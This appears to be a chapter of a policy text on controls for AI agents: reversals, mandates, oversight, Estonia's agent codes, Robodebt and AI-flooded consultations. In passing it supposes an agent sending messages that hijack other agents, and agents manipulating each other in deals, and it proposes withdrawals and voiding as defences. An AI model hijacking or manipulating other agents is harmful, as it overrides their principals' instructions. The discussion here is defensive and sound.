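Chargebacks let a card customer's bank take a disputed payment back from the seller, typically up to about 120 days later. They protect customers when fraud causes their agents to go wrong, but the seller may already have shipped the goods. If a shop makes £10 on a £200 sale and loses both the goods and the payment, it needs 19 more such sales to recover the loss. Chan and colleagues point out that sellers may also find it harder to predict demand if agents' orders can be reversed at any time, and so may resist making reversal easier.

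Chan and colleagues cite one example of a rollback, a prototype that returns software to an earlier saved state. A rollback can protect outsiders as well as the agent's user. If an agent sends other agents a message that hijacks them, the messaging system's operator could withdraw the message before more agents read it. Two principals could also agree to void their agents' deal if a neutral third party finds that one agent manipulated the other.

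Easy reversal may make people careless. Suppose a firm can pay £10 for a check that prevents a 1% chance of a £4,000 mistake. The expected loss without the check is £40, so the firm should buy it. If somebody else refunds every mistake in full, the firm has no financial reason to do so. Chan and colleagues suggest borrowing from insurance, for example by making the firm pay part of each loss. If the firm had to pay the first £1,500, its expected loss would be £15, and the check would again be worth buying.

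The table shows what can remain even when reversal goes well.

| Action | How to reverse it | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Changing a record in the firm's own system | Restore the saved value | Decisions that people based on the wrong value |
| Ordering timber | Cancel or return it | A restocking fee and a late start |
| Sending an instant transfer | Ask the recipient to return it | Money the recipient refuses to return or has spent |
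| Emailing payroll data to a supplier | Ask the supplier to delete it | The supplier knows the salaries |
| Moving a crane or other machine | Often impossible | Injury or damage, for which the firm can only pay compensation |

The 200 duplicate payments would fall in the middle of this range. They went to suppliers the firm knows, and many could deduct the extra money from their next invoice. If the firm recovered 95% of the £800,000, it would still lose £40,000. The clerk would also spend 50 hours arranging the recovery, at 15 minutes a supplier.

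Leaks are harder to undo, because people can't unlearn what they've seen and nobody can be sure of deleting every copy. A company can change leaked passwords, but not its customers' medical histories. Even a false tip could do lasting harm if it led the police to question an innocent person. Actions like these should be checked before the agent takes them, even if a person has to approve each one.

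## Redesigning a public service to work with agents

A public office can use mandates, limits, logs and reversals too. But it has to serve everyone, including people without an agent, so these controls must not take away anyone's existing rights.

### A property tax appeal

Suppose a valuation office sets the value of every home in a region, and owners pay 0.5% of that value in tax each year. The office receives 10,000 appeals a year, mostly as letters. Each takes a caseworker 90 minutes, so together they take 15,000 hours. Then AI agents double the number of appeals, and the office redesigns the process. The figures are illustrative, and nobody has tested this exact design.

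The office starts by letting owners log in to see their home's recorded floor area, recent sales nearby and the calculation behind the valuation. A record might list 112 square metres at £2,500 each, for a valuation of £280,000. An owner whose home measures 92 square metres can spot the mistake immediately, and one whose record is correct may decide not to appeal.

Next, the office replaces the letter with a choice of grounds, such as a wrong floor area, storm damage or a lower price for a similar home. Each ground requires particular evidence. A box for anything else holds up to 300 words, and a caseworker can ask for more. The office accepts one open appeal per home each year. This is easier to enforce than a cap per person, because an agent that invents extra people still can't invent extra homes.

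An agent needs a mandate to file an appeal. The homeowner approves the mandate with a digital ID. It names the owner, the home and the agent, and sets an expiry date. It lets the agent read the valuation record and submit one appeal, but not withdraw the appeal or accept a settlement. A relative or a charity adviser who helps the owner can use the same kind of mandate.

Software then decides the clear cases, but only in the owner's favour. If the building register confirms 92 square metres, the software lowers the valuation to £230,000 and the owner saves £250 a year. If the only evidence is a floor plan that an agent uploaded, the case goes to a person, because floor plans are easy to fake. Every other case the software can't grant also goes to a person, so a human reads every appeal before it is rejected. Caseworkers also check a random 5% of the automatic decisions.

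Suppose 40% of the 20,000 appeals are clear, a check of an automatic decision takes half an hour, and the new form halves the time for the rest to 45 minutes. The office then needs

12,000 × 0.75 hours + 400 × 0.5 hours = 9,200 hours.

That is less time than the office used to spend on half as many appeals. But if only 10% are clear and the rest take 75 minutes each, it needs about 22,500 hours and falls behind. The office can find out which estimate is closer by sorting 200 of last year's appeals by hand before it buys any software.

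Owners without an agent or digital ID can phone, write or visit, and staff fill in the same form with them. Their appeals join the same queue. The office should compare success rates between the routes. If owners with agents win more often on the same grounds, the form is probably too hard to complete alone.

The office can also act before anyone appeals. If a wrong floor area came from a developer's plan, other flats in the block probably have the same error, and the office can correct them all at once.

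### Estonia's agent codes

Estonia plans to give AI agents an official place in its public services. On 17 June 2026, Prime Minister Kristen Michal backed an advisory board's proposal to give agents digital identities, or "AI ID codes". According to the Estonian Government's *Prime Minister Michal* (2026), a user could let an agent only view data, prepare a document, draw up a payment, or act within a financial limit, so people would no longer have to give an assistant all of their own access.

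In *Built for Delegation*, Luukas Ilves (2026), a former chief information officer of the Estonian government, explains that Estonians already act for one another online under their own names. Every resident has an eleven-digit personal code that works like an address, so a thief gains nothing by knowing someone else's. An accountant logs in to the tax office's website as herself, and a separate record shows which company she acts for, what she may do and until when. For tax and customs reporting alone, Ilves can choose among more than 191 separate permissions.

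These records have no entry for software yet. ERR News' *Experts consider Estonia's plan to register AI agents dangerous* describes an e-resident, a foreigner with an Estonian digital identity, who uses Claude to deal with the tax board and manage bank accounts. He only occasionally enters a security code himself. The systems identify only him, just as the building firm's bank identified only the clerk.

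Under the design Ilves described in August, each person would get one linked machine identity, probably with a code that starts with a 9, and could run any number of agents through it. A service could then tell a person from their software. It would still need another way to tell which of that person's agents had made a mistake, or to cut off one without stopping the others.

The plan has shrunk since June. In September Anni Lehari, who leads a related government project, said that agents would not get personal identification codes and described the announcement as a communications tactic (ERR News' *AI agents will not get Estonian ID codes*). By October the economy minister, Liina Vahtras, had proposed an optional "agent code" in a central database. Earlier versions would have let companies register agents and let one person register several, but the state now intends to start with private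 individuals, with one agent each. That leaves out firms, even though an accounts office has more reason than most households to want an agent with limited permissions.

The cabinet approved the bill on 12 November (Деловые ведомости, *Правительство одобрило создание кода для ИИ-агентов, вызвавшее критику*, 2026). The bill would amend the Public Information Act, according to *Estonia's Code for AI* (Teige, 2026), and needs parliament's approval to become law.

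Cybernetica, a company that helped build Estonia's digital state, called the draft dangerous, and no ministry had approved it by the deadline. Cybernetica's development manager, Arne Ansper, argues that registering an agent achieves nothing unless it can also authenticate and sign as securely as a person with an ID card. An agent with a weaker credential and all its owner's permissions would make the whole system less secure. Vahtras replies that nobody has to use the code, and that the state can drop the idea without losing much if its technical group can't find a secure method. If she keeps to that, Ansper's fear would come true only if the state launched the code with a weaker credential anyway.

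The code covers the owner's side. An office that receives an agent's request also has to know how to check it, which is the subject of Lehari's project, Reason Reserve (Aruait in Estonian). Estonia's Information System Authority, RIA, runs it with a budget of €1 million. RIA's *Reason Reserve / Aruait* lists four areas of work:

- how an office can verify whom an agent represents and what it may do
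- what the office needs to know about the people and organisations responsible for the agent
- which standards and extra requirements agents and services should follow
- a test of one complete service, including where a person must approve or sign

RIA treats reading information, taking an action and signing as separate permissions, so an agent's permission to look up a valuation doesn't include permission to appeal against it. The project builds on the national electronic ID, X-tee, which lets organisations' systems exchange data securely, and Pääsuke, a service that checks who may represent whom.

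Part of an audit trail also exists, since people have been able to look up which public bodies viewed their data since 2017. The justice minister, Liisa Pakosta, credits this tool with exposing several misuses, according to ERR's *Valitsus liigub andmejälgija kohustuslikuks muutmisega edasi*.

| Part of the system | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Electronic ID, X-tee and Pääsuke | In use for people and organisations |
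| Tool that shows who viewed a person's data | In use for 22 databases; a bill would add about 300 |
| Agent code | Bill approved by the cabinet; no technical solution as of October |
| Reason Reserve | Under way since May; pilot and market consultation still to come as of October |

Lehari says the state has neither an overview of how AI could work in its 800 direct public services nor a secure way to give AI access to them. RIA expects the project to end in April 2028, while ERR News reports that it will end at the close of that year. Other governments can learn from Estonia's design choices now, but they will have to wait for evidence that the system works.

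### The Agentic State

Ilves also led a much more ambitious programme. In *The Agentic State*, Ilves, Kilian and colleagues (2025) divide government into ten layers, including service delivery, internal workflows, crisis response, rulemaking and procurement, and describe what agents could do in each. They expect a change as large as the invention of the bureaucratic state in the 19th century. Agents would tailor services to each person's circumstances, handle routine cases according to performance targets and pass only unusual ones to staff. "Living laws" would adjust continuously to meet their goals, and governments would pay suppliers for results.

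The case for personalised services starts from a real problem with organising services around "life events" such as the birth of a child, as many governments now do. In Estonia, redesigning the services for one major event has cost millions of euros. The result still doesn't suit someone like a single foreign mother who gives birth away from home, needs urgent medical care and has nowhere secure to live. An agent could combine the relevant services for her without anyone having planned for her exact situation.

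Any service that still needs people is unlikely to reach the zero marginal cost that Ilves and colleagues expect agents to make possible. In the valuation office, 60% of appeals take a caseworker 45 minutes, so at £30 an hour the average appeal costs £13.50 in staff time, excluding software.

They acknowledge that they are relatively optimistic about the technology's reliability, and that even the most digitally advanced governments were only beginning to experiment in 2025. They leave AI safety and ethics to other work. This matters because they want government to pursue outcomes instead of process, and the law requires much of the process in a tax or benefit decision.

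### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government used its Robodebt scheme to recover benefits it believed it had overpaid. The scheme pursued this money quickly and without a legal basis, using a simple calculation and no AI agents.

Benefits depended on a person's income in each fortnight, but tax records showed income for the whole year. The software divided the annual figure equally among the fortnights and, unless the person supplied better evidence, treated the result as their actual income for each one.

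Take someone who earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half a year, lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half. They earned A$13,000 in total and owe nothing. Averaged over 26 fortnights, their income appears to be A$500 in every fortnight, including the 13 when they were unemployed. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100, the software finds a debt of

(500 − 100) × 0.5 × 13 = A$2,600.

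To dispute the debt, people often had to find payslips that were several years old. At one point the scheme was sending about 20,000 letters a week, whereas staff had previously looked into about 20,000 cases a year.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It found that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that this use of averaging did not fit the law, but the proposal that went to cabinet said no new legislation was necessary. From 2017 a tribunal ruled against some of the debts. The department did not challenge those rulings in court, but it continued the scheme. In 2021 the Federal Court found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it.

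A rule that software may decide only in a person's favour would have blocked debts like these. An office that wants to automate adverse decisions needs written legal advice that its method is lawful, and should test the method on cases where it already knows the right answer. Checking even 100 of the debts calculated by averaging against actual payslips would probably have exposed the problem. If the office loses at a tribunal, it should also suspend every decision that uses the same method until lawyers have reviewed the method.

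The Royal Commission recommended that departments explain automated decisions in plain language and open their rules and algorithms to independent experts. These measures help people challenge a bad method, but only if somebody outside the department has the time and money to do so.

### Oversight after approval

Legal advice given at the start doesn't cover later changes. A supplier may update the model behind the valuation office's software in March, and the government may change the tax rules in April. *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations* (Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner, 2025) examines whether public bodies are set up to notice such changes. It draws on a review of research and interviews with six officials at six German agencies.

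The officials described separate units for data protection, cybersecurity and accessibility, some with the power to veto a project. Staff consult these units when a project starts, enters a new stage or uses a new kind of data. Oversight mostly stops once the unit approves the project. Relations between staff and the units were often adversarial, and some officials cut back their plans before asking for approval.

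This arrangement works poorly for agents because their behaviour can change between approvals and they often work across several departments. A separate unit could never keep up if it had to review every notable action. The three researchers therefore want the staff who do the work to supervise agents day to day, with some central coordination. Officials who had worked in teams that included oversight specialists said their projects ran more smoothly.

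Six interviews in one country can't show how common these problems are, and the first author recruited all the interviewees through a course he coordinated. The officials described how their agencies oversee digital projects in general. We can reasonably infer that this oversight will work worse for agents, but nobody has measured whether it does.

At the valuation office, caseworkers could review the weekly sample of automatic decisions, since they know what a plausible valuation looks like. A central team could watch for sudden changes in the share of appeals granted and have the authority to stop the software. Central checks matter because caseworkers who use a tool every day may come to trust it too much. The office would have to set aside paid hours for the caseworkers' reviews. The German officials, who already had heavy workloads, saw extra oversight duties as a burden.

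### Public consultations

A tax appeal has a right answer, or at least a range of defensible ones, whereas a public consultation gathers people's opinions. Offices have often taken a large response to a consultation as a sign of strong feeling. That was never very reliable, since organised groups have long sent form letters, but writing at least took some effort.

In Sydney, the operators of a go-kart track that risked losing its lease asked for support on social media. With help from AI, supporters sent the council 3,682 submissions. The previous record for a development application was 800. RadicalxChange's *Building the Canals Before the Flood* repeats the operators' boast that the 345,000 words would take staff 45 days to read. But the submissions averaged only 94 words, and one person reading 200 words a minute could finish them in about 29 hours. Recording and answering them would take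 longer. Interpreting the total is harder still, because it shows that the track had many motivated supporters but not how many residents would rather have a car park.

RadicalxChange, which campaigns for new forms of democratic participation, proposes measuring how varied a position's supporters are. Its preferred software groups people by how they respond to statements, then finds positions with support across the groups. Ten thousand copies of one letter would count as one view held by one group.

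Suppose the Sydney council heard from 3,600 go-kart fans and 80 neighbours, and asked both groups about two options. A simple way to score each option is to multiply its support in one group by its support in the other.

| Option | Fans in favour | Neighbours in favour | Total supporters | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the track as it is | 95% | 20% | 3,436 | 0.19 |
| Keep it, but close at 8 pm | 70% | 65% | 2,572 | 0.46 |

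The first option wins on headcount, but the second wins on the score. Sending another 10,000 fan letters with the same views would change the headcount but not the score. To manipulate the score, a campaigner would have to invent neighbours who disagree with the fans about most things but love go-karts. RadicalxChange wants checks on where submissions come from to catch this.

A submission from one engineer who shows that the site floods, or from one wheelchair user who can't reach the entrance, may deserve more weight than a popular compromise. Staff should therefore check submissions for new facts and legal objections separately from measuring opinion. To find out what residents want, the council could survey a random sample, which no campaign could add people to. About 1,000 replies would give a margin of error of about three percentage points, if the people who reply resemble those who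 don't.

RadicalxChange says similar tools have already worked well in places such as Taiwan and Japan. It has proposed a trial in five to ten offices of the US House of Representatives, which would measure staff hours saved and the accuracy of the summaries. The trial would provide useful evidence, especially if it also counted the important minority objections that the software missed.

From January 2027, California's SB 1159 will stop AI systems from requesting public records in their own right and from standing in for a real person at a public meeting. People may still use AI to request records if the volume and frequency are consistent with ordinary human participation, according to Sheppard's *California Government Access Law Amendments* (2026). The summary gives no number for "ordinary", so agencies and requesters may disagree about the limit.

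### Why fees come first

An office that already takes online payments can introduce a fee quickly. In their study of flooding, Schmitz and colleagues contrast this with redesign, which needs upfront funding, cooperation between agencies and often a change in the law.

Suppose the valuation office's redesign costs £1.5 million and takes two years. At £30 an hour, the new system would then save about £624,000 a year compared with handling 20,000 appeals the old way, and would repay its cost in under two and a half years. Until the launch, the office can decide only 10,000 appeals a year, so 20,000 would be waiting when the new system starts. Temporary staff could prevent this backlog for £450,000 a year.

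A £25 fee that deterred half the appeals would solve the office's problem almost immediately and bring in £250,000 a year. Most of the cost would fall on the deterred owners and would not appear in the office's accounts. If 40% of them would have won £250 a year each, they would together overpay £1 million in tax for every year the errors remained. An office that charges a fee while it builds something better should refund it for successful appeals and set an end date for it.

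Nobody has measured whether redesigned services cope better with surges caused by AI. The redesigns tried so far are minor, such as a South Korean service for checking whether a court case number is genuine. Schmitz and colleagues expect structured forms and digital identity to help because software can then process some cases without staff, fill in known data and enforce per-person limits.

Better evidence comes from the US in spring 2020, when many people suddenly needed money because of the pandemic. The tax authority paid most people automatically from records it already held, and had sent about 159 million payments by early June, less than ten weeks after Congress approved them. But unemployment benefits required individual claims. New claims passed six million in one week, and many people waited weeks or months for their money.

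The comparison favours proactive payment, but the two programmes did very different work. The automatic payments followed a simple formula, while unemployment offices had to establish why each person had lost their job and what they used to earn. The automatic system also sent nearly 1.1 million payments, worth almost $1.4 billion, to dead people, according to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending. People who hadn't filed tax returns often had to register, and some missed out.

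Correcting a floor area across a block of flats is like the automatic payments, because the office already has the facts and the formula. Deciding how much a noisy road reduces a home's value is more like an unemployment claim, and the wait for those decisions will still depend on how many caseworkers the office employs.
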